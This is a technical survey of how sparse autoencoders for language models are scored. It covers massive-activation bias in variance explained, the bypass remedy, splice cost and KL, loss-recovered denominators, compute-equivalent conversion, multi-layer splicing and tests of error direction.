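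The example shows why removing one tile does so much damage. Without its second latent, the first run's reconstruction is (50, 87, 0). It has lost half of PC1 and gained a large component in a direction where the activation had none, because the second latent no longer cancels the first in that direction. To see which change did the harm, Delisle and Tan removed only the part of each latent's contribution that lay outside PC1. In GPT-2 this did 97% as much damage as removing the whole latents. The figure was lower in some models (71% in Llama-3.1-8B, for example), but broken cancellation was the main cause of the damage in all nine models they tested.

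If the problem comes from the lack of a penalty on coefficients, adding one should help. The pair in the example needs coefficients that sum to 200, while a single latent along PC1 needs 100. Delisle and Tan added a penalty on the sum of the coefficients to a TopK SAE on GPT-2, and sharing among the top 50 rose from 6% to 95%. L0 barely changed (64.0 to 63.5) and the content FVU stayed at 13.9%, so no reconstruction score could have distinguished these SAEs. The number of partly aligned latents rose from 65 to about 1,300, rather than falling to a single latent on PC1, and most of them now recurred between runs.

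Ordinary ReLU SAEs, which have this penalty built in, shared at least 95% of their top 50 in every model. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect a simpler solution from them. The optimal ReLU SAE for a single number that is non-zero on most tokens has exactly two latents, which point in opposite directions. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues found these opposing pairs among dense latents.

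### Removing the direction before training

Delisle and Tan's remedy, which they call bypass, subtracts the PC1 component from each activation and trains the SAE on the remainder. They add the original PC1 component to the reconstruction before putting it back into the model. The table compares standard and bypass SAEs.

| Model | Top-50 sharing | Content FVU | Splice cost (rise in loss, nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
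| Qwen-2.5-7B | 6% → 99.5% | 33.0% → 21.8% | 0.115 → 0.065 |
| GPT-2 | 5.5% → 73% | 14.1% → 13.7% | 0.081 → 0.074 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 6% → 92% | 22.7% → 22.3% | 0.108 → 0.097 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.5% → 94.5% | 25.5% → 24.3% | 0.089 → 0.086 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 87% → 93.5% | 20.8% → 20.6% | 0.089 → 0.084 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 92% → 94.5% | 21.7% → 21.5% | 0.080 → 0.078 |

The standard Qwen SAE has a splice cost of 0.115 nats, which is close to that of the other models and less than half that of Pythia-6.9B (0.238). Someone who checked both usual measures would have seen 99.96% of variance explained and an unremarkable splice cost, with no reason to suspect that a third of the content variance was missing. The problem shows up in the splice cost only when it is compared with the bypass SAE's, which is 44% lower.

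Sharing improved greatly in every affected model, but only Qwen's content error fell by much. On tokens with massive activations, the standard SAEs for GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen used about 63 of their 64 latents on directions aligned with PC1, leaving almost none for content. On ordinary tokens, GPT-2 used about 3 latents this way, while Qwen used 27. Bypass frees these latents. It also stores one extra number per token, the PC1 coefficient, but this explains little of Qwen's improvement, because the Qwen SAE kept 99% of the gain with 63 latents plus that coefficient.

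Some of Qwen's 33% comes from the massive tokens, which are 2% of tokens and contribute about a quarter of the content error. In a separate test on ordinary tokens only, the standard SAE left 28% of the content variance unexplained, and bypass with a matched budget left 24%.

Bypass makes only the top-ranked latents reproducible. In GPT-2, the share of all latents that recurred fell from 47% to 44%. Average accuracy in sparse probing with 20 latents changed by less than one percentage point in every model. The clearest practical benefit was in editing. Delisle and Tan tried to switch a model's preference between "is" and "are" by changing five latents chosen from the top 50. With the standard ranking, this never worked in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen. With bypass, it worked in 7%, 38% and 2% of cases, respectively. In Gemma-2-2B, the success rate was about 64% with either SAE.

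Leaving latents aligned with PC1 out of the ranking gives much of this benefit without retraining an existing dictionary. Delisle and Tan excluded latents whose squared cosine with PC1 was at least 0.01, which removed between 0.7% and 4% of latents. The 50 most important remaining latents were shared at rates of 77.5% to 96%. Excluding latents from the ranking doesn't change the reconstruction, so the content FVU stays the same.

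### Released dictionaries

Most people download SAEs instead of training them, so Delisle and Tan also scored several public releases. Google's Gemma Scope and Gemma Scope 2 cover its Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 models. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) provides 256 SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, covers seven Qwen models.

| Release | Median content FVU ÷ total FVU |
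|---|---|
| Qwen Scope, all tokens | 98.8 |
| Qwen Scope, without the longest activations | about 1.03 |
| Gemma Scope 2 | 2.1 |
| Gemma Scope | 1.05 |
| OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs | 1.03 |
| Llama Scope | 1.02 |

The low ratios come from how the developers prepared the activations and which tokens Delisle and Tan counted. Delisle and Tan left special tokens, such as the marker at the start of a text, out of the scores for Llama Scope and both Gemma releases. For Llama Scope, this removes most of the massive activations. A middle-layer SAE from Llama Scope explains 63% of the variance, and Delisle and Tan's SAE on the same layer explains 99.2%. For content variance, the figures are 62% and 74.5%, which narrows the gap from 36 percentage points to 12. Delisle and Tan's SAE also uses twice as many latents per token, which may explain part of the remaining gap.

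Medians can also mislead. Gemma Scope's ratio is 1.05 overall but 1.25 in the middle of Gemma-2-2B and 1.56 in the middle of Gemma-2-9B.

OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs use the per-token scaling of Gao and colleagues, so a massive token counts no more than any other. When Delisle and Tan measured the same dictionary's error in the original units, the ratio was 10.9 instead of 1.03. *ScopeSAE* (2026) also normalises each token, and stores the scale to restore the original size afterwards. Scaling makes the score more informative, but it doesn't always produce a better SAE. For Qwen-2.5-7B, training on scaled activations raised the content FVU in the original units from 32% to 47%, and splicing in the reconstructions hurt the model's performance more.

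The Qwen team instead dropped extremely long activations from training, most often those of first tokens, without giving a cutoff. Delisle and Tan therefore tried cutoffs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median length. On one middle-layer SAE, any of the three removed 0.8% of tokens, with this effect:

| | Variance explained | Content FVU |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 77% | 2,077% |
| Without the longest 0.8% | 67% | 34% |

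The SAE scores better on total variance when the evaluation includes tokens on which it fails completely. A content FVU of 2,077% means its error is about twenty times that of always predicting the mean. The ratio also depends on the cutoff for removing tokens. In a late layer, a cutoff of 20 times the median removed no tokens and left the ratio at 4.0, while a cutoff of 10 times the median reduced it to 1.1.

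Filtering is reasonable if users of the SAE also filter, leaving the original activation in place at the tokens that the filter excludes. When Delisle and Tan trained a GPT-2 SAE on filtered activations and spliced in its reconstruction at every token, the model's loss was 5.32 nats, against 4.11 with a standard SAE.

### Where the problem is small, and where dropping a token fixes it

The Gemma 2 models are the least affected. PC1 accounts for 70% to 78% of their variance, their most important latents already recur between runs, and bypass changes little. Their total FVU is still only a quarter to a third of their content FVU. The problem also depends on the layer. In the last layer of Pythia-1.4B, PC1 accounts for only 11% of the variance, and 96% of the top 50 latents recurred without any correction.

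Leaving out the first token is the simplest fix, and for some models it is enough:

| Model | PC1's share, all tokens | PC1's share without the first token |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% |
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 66.7% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% |

Dropping the first token doesn't help with Qwen, which also has massive activations at later tokens. Even for Llama, it works only if the text begins with the model's usual start marker. When Delisle and Tan dropped the first token from text without the marker, PC1 carried 91% of the variance. Measuring $w_1$ on the tokens actually used is safer than relying on a rule about which to drop.

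Passage length matters for the same reason. Delisle and Tan scored a released SAE for Pythia-160M on passages of different lengths. It explained 97.6% of the variance with 128-token passages and 88.1% with 2,049-token passages, while its content FVU hardly changed (19.4% and 17.8%). First tokens make up a larger share of shorter passages, so more of the variance is easy to explain. Most of Delisle and Tan's experiments used passages of at most 128 tokens, which makes PC1 look more dominant than it would be in long documents. However, PC1's share in Qwen was still 99.8% at 512 tokens.

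### Image models

Sun, Chen and colleagues also found massive activations in vision transformers, at patches that vary from image to image. In DINOv2-base, a widely used image model, PC1 carries 96.2% of the variance across patches. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for this model had a total FVU of 1.3% and a content FVU of 34%, 26 times as high. Bypass reduced the content FVU only to 33%.

Adding a register to the model changed the score more. Registers are extra tokens where an image model can store these large values instead of in the patches. When Delisle and Tan added one to DINOv2-base without retraining the model, PC1's share fell to 4% and the variance explained by a newly trained SAE fell from 98.7% to 58.5%. Most of that drop comes from losing the easily reconstructed direction, although the content FVU also rose, to 43%.

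A high score for an image model is therefore hard to judge on its own. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* reports 99.78% variance explained on activations that are centred but not normalised. If PC1 had the same share of the variance there as in DINOv2-base, the content FVU could be as high as 6%, which would still be very good. If its share were as high as in Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAE would explain less variance than PC1 alone.

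### Whitening

Whitening rescales every direction to a variance of one, whereas bypass treats a single direction separately. It rotates the activations onto their principal components and divides each coefficient by its standard deviation. Sarawatula and Klindt (2025), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, tested this on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, converting the reconstructions back to the original units before scoring them. For TopK SAEs, the average variance explained fell from 84% to 79% and loss recovered from 99% to 97%, while the accuracy of sparse probing with a single latent rose from 75% to 81%. ReLU SAEs changed by similar amounts.

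Two further tests remove latents linked to one concept and check the effect on classifiers. Scores on these tests improved clearly for ReLU SAEs but not for TopK SAEs. One ReLU score rose by 372%, but only from 0.02 to 0.10.

We should expect some fall in variance explained from a method that gives PC1 no special weight, but that can't be the only cause, because loss recovered fell as well. Sarawatula and Klindt suggest that whitening also amplifies directions that contain only noise, so the SAE uses some of its latents to reconstruct them. The gain in probing probably doesn't come from handling PC1 better, since bypass also handled PC1 better and left probing almost unchanged.

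Delisle and Tan tried a milder form of whitening on Qwen-2.5-7B, where PC1 is most dominant. The total FVU rose to 2.4 times that of the standard SAE, which is much worse by the usual score. But the content FVU fell from 32% to 20%, and the model's loss with the reconstruction in place fell from 2.50 to 2.46 nats. Whitening doesn't improve every model, though. On GPT-2 the content FVU fell only slightly, and the loss rose from 4.11 to 4.14 nats.

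## Put the reconstruction back into the model

Whitening on GPT-2 showed that a better fit to the activations doesn't guarantee that the model works better. The direct test is to run the model with the reconstruction in place of the original activations and measure how much worse it predicts text.

### The procedure

1. Run the model on held-out text and record its probabilities for every next token.
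2. Run the same text again up to the SAE's layer, then encode and decode each token's activation.
3. Undo any centring or scaling that the SAE's training used, write the reconstruction in place of the activation, and run the remaining layers.
4. Compare the new probabilities with the recorded ones.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with the original activation in place of the reconstruction. Nothing should change, and if something does, the code has a bug.

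Step 4 has two common versions. Let $p$ be the original model's probabilities at some position, $q$ the probabilities after the splice, and $y$ the token that really came next. The cross-entropy loss is the average of $-\log p(y)$, with natural logarithms, so its unit is the nat. The splice cost is the rise in this loss:

$$\text{splice cost} = \mathbb{E}\,\big[\log p(y) - \log q(y)\big]$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the two sets of probabilities over the whole vocabulary:

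$$\mathrm{KL} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_v p(v)\,\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}\Big]$$

Gao and colleagues report both, and call the splice cost "delta cross-entropy". In their GPT-2 experiments, each measure followed a clean power law in the squared error when they held L0 fixed and changed only the dictionary size. The relation did not hold when they changed the number of active latents after training. It also differed between methods, with TopK SAEs damaging the model's predictions less than SAEs with other activation functions at the same squared error. Squared error is therefore a poor guide to splice cost when comparing different families of SAEs, though it is a fair one within a single family.

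The damage from splicing in a reconstruction depends on both the encoder and the dictionary. In *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, Mendoza-Smith (2026) kept some dictionaries fixed and replaced their encoders with a slow search that adds one latent at a time, choosing the direction that best matches the part of the activation not yet reconstructed. For one dictionary on Llama-3.2-1B, reconstructions from the original encoder avoided 61% of the damage done by setting the activations to zero, while reconstructions from the search avoided 73% with the same number of latents. A reconstruction can therefore do a lot of damage even when the dictionary's directions are good, because the encoder chooses badly among them.

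### Cross-entropy or KL

KL divergence is useful because it compares the two models' full output distributions, while cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the token that came next. Suppose the original model gives three candidate tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the spliced model gives them 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. If the first token is the right one, the loss is 0.69 nats for both models, so the splice doesn't increase it. The KL divergence is 0.42 nats because the probabilities of the second and third tokens have been swapped.

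Over many tokens, the difference is smaller than this example suggests. If the second token comes next 40% of the time in such contexts, the splice cost includes the change on those occasions. If the text followed the model's own probabilities exactly, the two measures would have the same average. The averages can differ when the model's probabilities don't match the text. A splice that happens to correct a mistake lowers the loss, which can cancel damage elsewhere. KL is never negative, so it counts both the correction and the damage as changes. KL also needs less text for a stable estimate because it uses the full set of probabilities at each position, not a single sampled token.

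Cross-entropy is useful because we may not want to explain every change in the model's predictions. If the spliced model gives the right token a much lower probability, it has probably lost information the original model used. Shifts in probability among wrong tokens could just be noise. KL partly meets this objection because it weights each token by the original model's probability, so changes among unlikely tokens mostly don't count. But a decomposition meant to explain the model should also explain its confident mistakes, and cross-entropy can improve when a reconstruction removes them. KL is the better measure of faithfulness, while the increase in cross-entropy is easier to compare with familiar losses. Both come from the same two runs, so there is little reason to report only one.

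### How the denominator raises the score

A splice cost in nats means little to someone who doesn't know the model, so many papers turn it into a percentage called loss recovered. Rajamanoharan and colleagues define it with zero ablation as the reference, which means replacing every activation at that layer with a vector of zeros:

$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{L_{splice} - L_{clean}}{L_{zero} - L_{clean}}$$

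Loss recovered is 100% for a perfect reconstruction and 0% for an SAE that always returns zeros. If a model has a clean loss of 2 nats, a spliced loss of 3 and a zero-ablated loss of 13, loss recovered is 1 − 1/11, or 91%. Yet the 1-nat rise in loss means the typical probability of the right token has fallen to 37% of what it was.

The score is high because the denominator is very large. Setting the residual stream to zero halfway through a model erases everything the model has computed about the text so far. The model then predicts about as well as a uniform guess over the vocabulary, which gives a loss of 10.8 nats with GPT-2's 50,257 tokens and 12.5 nats with the 256,000 tokens of the Gemma 2 models. The size of the vocabulary can therefore affect the percentage.

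Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team describes an SAE for GPT-2 XL with a loss recovered of around 97.5%. Splicing in its reconstruction raises the model's loss from 2.88 to 3.06 nats. This 0.18-nat increase means that the typical probability of the right token falls by about 16%.

The denominator is the same for all SAEs on the same layer of the same model, tested on the same text. It can't change which SAE scores higher, but it can make the gap between them look small. Mendoza-Smith trained SAEs in which each decoder direction has only a few non-zero numbers, to save storage. On layer 12 of Qwen2.5-3B, the most compressed one recovered 82.8% of the loss and a standard SAE recovered 98.3%. Mendoza-Smith describes this as retaining 84% of the standard SAE's score. But the compressed SAE left 17.2% of the loss unrecovered and the standard SAE left 1.7%, so splicing in the compressed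 SAE raises the model's loss ten times as much.

The compressed SAE's reconstruction was also poor, with an error that averaged 76% of the activation's length. On layer 12 of Llama-3.2-1B, the same design had a relative error of about 76% too, but recovered only 61% of the loss. Part of this gap in recovered loss may come from different denominators, but we can't tell how much from the percentages alone.

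Loss recovered can go below zero too. On a later layer of Pythia-70M, even Mendoza-Smith's standard SAE did worse than a vector of zeros.

Other papers use the same name for a different formula. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026) divides the loss added by the splice by the clean loss, and warns readers not to compare the result with scores that use an ablation. The table shows three versions of the score for the invented model, assuming that replacing every activation with the mean gives a loss of 7 nats.

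| Splice cost divided by | Denominator, nats | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Damage from zero ablation | 11 | 91% |
| Damage from mean ablation | 5 | 80% |
| Clean loss | 2 | 50% |

### Zero or mean as the reference

Zero ablation is still used. Mendoza-Smith (2026) normalises by it, and *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* points out that SAE Lens, a popular software library, also normalises its score this way.

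When Rajamanoharan and colleagues published their work on Gated SAEs, a commenter objected that, with zero ablation as the baseline, GPT-2 would probably "recover" 90% of GPT-4's loss despite having a tiny fraction of its abilities. Arthur Conmy, one of the paper's authors, agreed that zero ablation isn't a great baseline. He said they had used it mostly for continuity with Anthropic's earlier work, and because using a mean would require explaining which text it was computed on. Their updated paper gave the raw losses so that readers could scale them as they liked.

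The argument for using the mean as the reference point is that it removes the information about the particular text but keeps the constant part of the activation, which later layers were trained with. A vector of zeros removes both. Massive activations are an extreme case, since LLaMA2-7B depends on them but works just as well when they are replaced with their averages. Zeros put the model in a state that did not occur in training, and much of the resulting loss does not come from missing information.

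*Zero and mean ablation disagree about which head drives this*, a post on LessWrong, shows how much the two methods can differ in a related use. Its author trained a TopK SAE on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, found a latent that seemed to respond to repeated sequences, and looked for the attention head behind it. Replacing one head's output with zeros cut the latent's activity by 57%, while replacing it with the head's average output raised the activity by 7%. The author had already begun writing up the zero-ablation result as a circuit in which one head drives one latent. The most natural reading is that the latent depended on the head's constant output and not on information the head took from the text. The disagreement appeared with three separately trained SAEs, but only in one layer of one model, and the exact percentages come from a single run. The experiment ablated a head and not a whole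 layer, so it supports the general case against zero ablation but doesn't show how much loss recovered would change.

Another advantage of mean ablation is that an SAE that always returns the mean scores zero on both loss recovered and variance explained.

One still has to choose which mean to use. Delisle and Tan found that fixing PC1 in Llama-3.1-8B at its overall average did great damage, while fixing it at its average for each token position did none. A mean that keeps position is a less destructive reference and so gives a lower, stricter score. Whichever reference point it uses, a paper still needs to print the clean, spliced and ablated losses so that readers can calculate the percentage they prefer.

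### Converting the loss into compute

Gao and colleagues propose a different scale, the amount of training compute a model would need to reach the spliced model's loss. They trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4 activations from 40 billion tokens, taken at a layer five-sixths of the way through the model. The SAE recovered 98.2% of the loss when measured against zero ablation, but the spliced model's loss was what one would expect from a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

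The conversion uses a scaling curve. When a developer trains a series of models in the same way with increasing compute, the loss usually falls along a smooth curve of the form

$$L(C) = E + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

Here $E$ is a floor that no amount of compute gets below, and $A$ and $\alpha$ come from fitting the curve to the series. If we measure $C$ as a fraction of the original model's compute, the original has $C = 1$ and a loss of $E + A$. A spliced model with splice cost $s$ has a loss of $E + A + s$. Solving for the compute that would give this loss:

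$$C = \left(\frac{A}{A+s}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

The table uses a floor of 1.5, $A = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.15$, which give a clean loss of 2 nats. It uses a zero-ablated loss of 13 nats. These constants are invented, though one row is close to the GPT-4 result.

| Splice cost, nats | Loss recovered | Equivalent compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 99.5% | 53% |
| 0.1 | 99.1% | 30% |
| 0.2 | 98.2% | 11% |
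| 0.5 | 95.5% | 1% |
| 1.0 | 90.9% | 0.07% |

Rows that differ by less than one percentage point in the second column can differ by a factor of three in the third. Late in training, a large increase in compute lowers the loss only slightly, so a small rise in loss is equivalent to a large cut in compute. The same rise matters less in a weak model. On this curve, going from 2.0 to 2.5 nats is equivalent to cutting compute by 99%, while going from 4.5 to 5.0 is equivalent to cutting it by 64%.

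The result depends heavily on the curve's exponent, $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.1$ instead of 0.15, a 0.2-nat increase in loss from splicing is equivalent to 3% of the compute, and with $\alpha = 0.2$ it is 19%. Estimating the exponent accurately requires a series of smaller models trained on the same kind of data with the same recipe, with their losses measured on the same text. OpenAI had such a series for GPT-4, but most people who train SAEs on a downloaded model have to use a curve fitted to other models.

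Conmy objected that the measure needs facts about smaller models that can't be obtained from the SAE and its model. The reply was that smaller models take little compute compared with the large one, and that many model families, such as Pythia, already include them. But downloaded models in the same family don't always share one recipe, and a few points leave the exponent uncertain. In most cases, the estimate will probably be accurate to within a factor of three at best, which is still enough to tell 50% from 1%.

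A more basic limit is that two models with the same loss can be good at different things. A small model typically hasn't learned the rarer patterns in its training data, while a spliced model may retain some of them but make odd mistakes on easy text. "Equivalent to 10% of the compute" therefore measures the size of the damage but doesn't show which abilities the spliced model has lost.

### Whether a large loss makes an SAE useless

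Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, used this conversion to argue that the SAEs of the time reconstructed activations very badly. Bushnaq extrapolated published scaling curves and estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs usually reduces a model to the level of one trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the compute. The best case Bushnaq knew of was the GPT-4 SAE, at a tenth. Few papers gave enough information for the conversion, so the estimate for most other SAEs was a guess, but Bushnaq would have been surprised to see a result equivalent to even half the compute on any model that wasn't tiny.

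Bushnaq thought that outsiders missed this because papers plot the loss on a linear scale or report loss recovered. The worry is that an SAE might capture only half of a model's features, or a tenth, and still raise the loss by only a small fraction of a nat, because a few common features account for most of the model's ability to predict ordinary text. A reply in the discussion pointed out that KL has the same problem. A large model with 95% of its circuits destroyed might still get the most common predictions roughly right, so the same KL could mean far more destruction in GPT-4 than in GPT-2.

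Nobody in the exchange defended loss recovered. One researcher agreed that effective compute was the right way to look at the damage, but wanted a second axis for whether people can write necessary and sufficient explanations of when each latent fires. Another accepted the point about compute but found the conversion too difficult for routine use, and preferred the plain change in loss. This researcher also made the main reply to Bushnaq, arguing that an SAE can be a useful tool even if it greatly reduces effective compute, and that the field should judge SAEs by how much they help with practical tasks.

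Both positions can be right, because they concern different uses. Someone who runs an SAE alongside a model to flag suspicious transcripts never puts the reconstruction back, so the latents only need to detect what they are supposed to detect. If someone claims that the latents explain how the model reaches its answers, the spliced model's performance matters, because it shows how much the latents can account for on their own. If the spliced model performs like one trained with 1% of the compute, the explanation leaves out most of what the original model gained from the other 99%. A paper should specify the intended use before describing the performance lost to splicing as acceptable.

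### Splicing at several layers at once

All these figures come from replacing activations at a single layer. Tracing a computation from input to output requires latents at many layers, and the increases in loss could add up. If splicing in the reconstruction at each of 24 layers raised the loss by 0.1 nats, and these increases simply added, the total increase would be 2.4 nats, more than doubling the loss of a model that starts at 2 nats.

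Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *RESAE*, tested this on Pythia-1.4B with SAEs at layers 0, 6, 12 and 18. They compare the joint cost with the sum of the costs of splicing at each layer alone, and call the difference overinteraction:

$$OI = \Delta_{joint} - \sum_\ell \Delta_\ell$$

For ordinary SAEs it was strongly negative, especially when few latents were active. Splicing at all four layers together did much less damage than the sum of the damage from splicing at each layer alone. One likely reason is that the SAEs lose much of the same information. Once the SAE at layer 0 has dropped something, the one at layer 6 can't drop it again. This is mildly good news, though a full circuit would need far more than four layers.

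Their own method is meant to keep the SAEs from encoding the same information. For each pair of neighbouring layers in the set, they fit a linear map that predicts the later activation from the earlier one, and train the later SAE only on what the map fails to predict. To reconstruct the later activation, they apply the map to the earlier layer's reconstruction and add the later SAE's output.

The residualised SAEs explained less variance, between 78% and 86% depending on the number of latents, against 82% to 90% for ordinary SAEs. Their effect on the model depended on what each SAE received as input:

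- With clean inputs, every SAE encodes the activation from an unmodified run. Here the residualised SAEs gave a lower loss at every sparsity level. With 320 latents per layer the loss was 2.398 nats, compared with 2.260 for the untouched model.
- With sequential inputs, each SAE encodes whatever arrives after the earlier replacements, so later SAEs see activations unlike those they were trained on. Ordinary SAEs did better when very few latents were active, and residualised SAEs did better at 160 and 320.

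The sequential test is the relevant one for running a model on several SAEs. The clean-input test is weaker than it looks because later layers of a transformer depend on earlier ones only through the residual stream. If we overwrite the whole stream at layer 18 with a reconstruction of the clean activation, we also erase the effects of every earlier splice. For ordinary SAEs, replacing four layers this way should therefore give the same loss as replacing layer 18 alone.

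The comparison also isn't at equal sparsity. An ordinary reconstruction at layer 18 uses 320 latents. The residualised one is built through the chain of maps, so it uses the latents of all four layers, about 1,280 in total, including with sequential inputs. Some of the advantage may come from the extra latents. Still, in these experiments the SAEs with the higher variance explained clearly did more damage to the model.

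An overinteraction near zero makes the joint increase in loss predictable from the single-layer increases, which is why Poduval and colleagues treat it as desirable, but it doesn't measure quality. Suppose each SAE in one set of four raises the loss by 0.3 nats when inserted alone, and all four together raise it by 0.7. In another set, each raises it by 0.2 alone, and all four together raise it by 0.8. The first set has an overinteraction of −0.5 and the second has zero, but the first raises the loss less when all four are in place.

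Researchers who trace circuits often build a replacement model, in which sparse latents stand in for parts of the original at many layers. Many use transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict an MLP block's output from its input, so that the latents replace the block's computation instead of describing its result. The researchers then record the difference between the true and predicted outputs on the text under study and add it back as an error term, which avoids any drop in the model's performance on that text.

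With the error terms included, the replacement model gives exactly the original outputs on that text. This makes it possible to study a circuit without the damage from splicing, but it also means that any decomposition would show zero damage. Even a transcoder that always predicted zero would pass, because the error term would contain the whole output. The informative measurements are the shares of the effect on the answer that pass through the latents and through the error terms, and the damage from splicing when the error terms are left out.

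Deleting the error terms is a harsh test. If the important latents later in the circuit stop firing, the errors may have contained information that those latents depend on. But the deletion also gives the later layers unusual activations, which alone might stop the latents from firing. The result is easier to interpret when compared with a run that removes something else of the same size.

The increase in loss from splicing in a reconstruction also depends on which part of the model it replaces. As Conmy noted, an SAE on the output of an attention layer usually affects the loss little, one on an MLP block affects it more, and one on the residual stream affects it most. An attention layer or MLP block only adds to the residual stream, and everything from earlier layers passes around it unchanged. A small increase in loss from a transcoder at one layer is therefore a weaker result than the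 same increase from a residual stream SAE.

### Rare behaviour and small groups of tokens

The loss increase from splicing is averaged over ordinary text, where most tokens are easy to predict. Suppose that one token in 200 depends on some ability of interest, such as following an argument in a rare language or recognising a dangerous request. The splice raises the loss on these tokens by 3 nats, which cuts the probability of the right token to a twentieth of its previous value, and leaves the loss on all other tokens unchanged. The average loss rises by 3/200, or 0.015 nats. With the invented model's denominator of 11 nats, loss recovered is 99.9%, and even the compute conversion gives a reassuring 82%.

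An ability like this may be the reason for studying the model. The remedy is to compute the splice cost separately for groups of tokens chosen in advance, by language, subject, position in the passage or the behaviour in question, and to report the worst-affected tokens as well as the mean. A single average can miss a lot of damage. Qwen-2.5-7B's splice cost was unremarkable even though a third of its content variance was missing.

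The short test passages also limit what the score can detect. Gao and colleagues used 64 tokens throughout, and Mendoza-Smith used 128. At these lengths, an SAE could discard everything a model needs to recall a name from three pages earlier without affecting the score.

Testing the model on tasks would catch some of this. One suggestion in the discussion of Bushnaq's criticism was to run MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects, with and without the SAE and compare the results subject by subject. Another was to talk to the model with the SAE inserted for a while and see how it is worse. One participant had seen a little work of this kind but thought the question deserved much more.

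Multiple-choice exams are also limited because the model has to get only one token right per question. In a long answer, the model conditions on its own earlier output, so one error can affect everything after it. If a splice leaves each token choice unchanged with 99% probability, independently of the others, a 200-token answer stays the same only 13% of the time. Many of the changed answers will be just as good, so the comparison should grade the answers rather than count differences. Grading complete answers with the reconstruction in place is a closer test than any next-token score for a decomposition that is supposed to explain how a model reasons or writes code.

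## Check whether the error falls where the model is sensitive

Squared error depends on an error's length but not its direction. The rest of the model responds strongly to some directions and hardly at all to others, so two SAEs with the same variance explained can raise the model's loss by very different amounts when their reconstructions replace the original activations.

Suppose a model chooses between two tokens using only the first coordinate of an activation, which gives the log-odds of the first token. If the activation is (3, 4), the first token's probability is 95%. One SAE reconstructs the activation as (3, 2) and another as (1, 4). Both errors have length 2, but the first leaves the probability at 95%, while the second lowers it to 73%, a KL divergence of 0.17 nats.

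For a small error $e$ in a real model, the divergence is approximately

$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac12\, e^\top F e$$

where $F$, the Fisher information matrix, records how strongly the output probabilities respond to each direction. If $e$ is equally likely to point in any of the $d$ dimensions' directions, the average is $\tfrac12 \|e\|^2\,\mathrm{tr}(F)/d$, which depends only on the error's length and the model's average sensitivity. An SAE error that does more damage than this lies in directions to which the model is more sensitive than average.

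### Gurnee's equal-distance test

In 2024, Wes Gurnee made this comparison with SAEs for the residual stream of GPT-2 small, on 2 million tokens of text. For each activation, Gurnee drew a random point at the same distance from the activation as the SAE's reconstruction. Gurnee then ran the model with the reconstructions and again with the random points. The reconstructions produced a KL divergence 2.2 to 4.5 times as high as the random points did, depending on the layer.

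Gurnee then checked several simpler explanations:

| Possible explanation | Control | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The reconstructions are too short | Shrink the original activation to the reconstruction's length | KL close to zero |
| The same | Stretch the reconstruction to the original length | KL slightly higher than before |
| Equal distance is the wrong match | Draw random points at the same angle to the original as the reconstruction | About the same KL as the equal-distance points |
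| Errors build up across tokens | Replace the activation at one token only | Reconstructions still more than twice as harmful at that token |

The gap was therefore not due to shrinkage. It also didn't come from a few extreme tokens, since the whole distribution of KL values was higher. But when Gurnee compared individual reconstructions with 500 random points each, many did about as much damage as a typical random point, and many did far more. For SAEs on attention outputs, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7.

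Gurnee called the errors pathological, and worried that reducing squared error further might not make SAEs more faithful to the model. One commenter read the result more favourably, arguing that a model with many features in superposition must be insensitive to small amounts of interference along each feature's direction. A random error in 768 dimensions changes the reading along any one direction by only about 1/28 of the error's length, so the model could filter most of it out, while an error along a few real features would get through. On this account, harmful errors could be a sign that the SAE's directions are right. Gurnee replied that reconstructions should then be consistently worse than random points, which didn't fit the large variation.

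### A more realistic random direction

Gurnee also suggested that the random points might be a poor baseline. If real activations occupied only half the dimensions and the other half had no effect on the model's output, half of a random error's squared length would have no effect either. An SAE error of the same size confined to the half that matters would then do twice as much damage. By the same arithmetic, ratios of 2.2 to 4.5 would arise, without anything unusual about the SAE's errors, if GPT-2 responded equally to between about 170 and 350 of its 768 dimensions and not at all to the rest.

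Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel (2024) provided part of the evidence for this reply, although they didn't test SAE errors. They pushed GPT-2 activations in various directions and measured how much the output changed. Directions drawn uniformly from the whole space had much less effect than directions towards random activations with a realistic mean and covariance. Directions towards another real activation seemed to have the most effect.

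Their choice of direction had a flaw, which Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, identified. Moving from an activation $x$ a fraction $t$ of the way towards another activation $x'$ gives

$$x + t(x' - x) = (1-t)\,x + t\,x'$$

This adds new content but also erases some of the original, and the erasure alone can change the output a lot. Lee and Heimersheim instead moved $x$ along $x_1 - x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ were two other real activations in one version and random vectors with matching mean and covariance in the other. Any constant part of the activations cancels in the difference. If activations are sums of features, the remainder is a mixture of features with both positive and negative coefficients.

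The two versions gave similar results, so the apparent extra effect of real activations in the earlier experiment probably came from erasing the original. Heimersheim later added a note to that report expressing less confidence in it.

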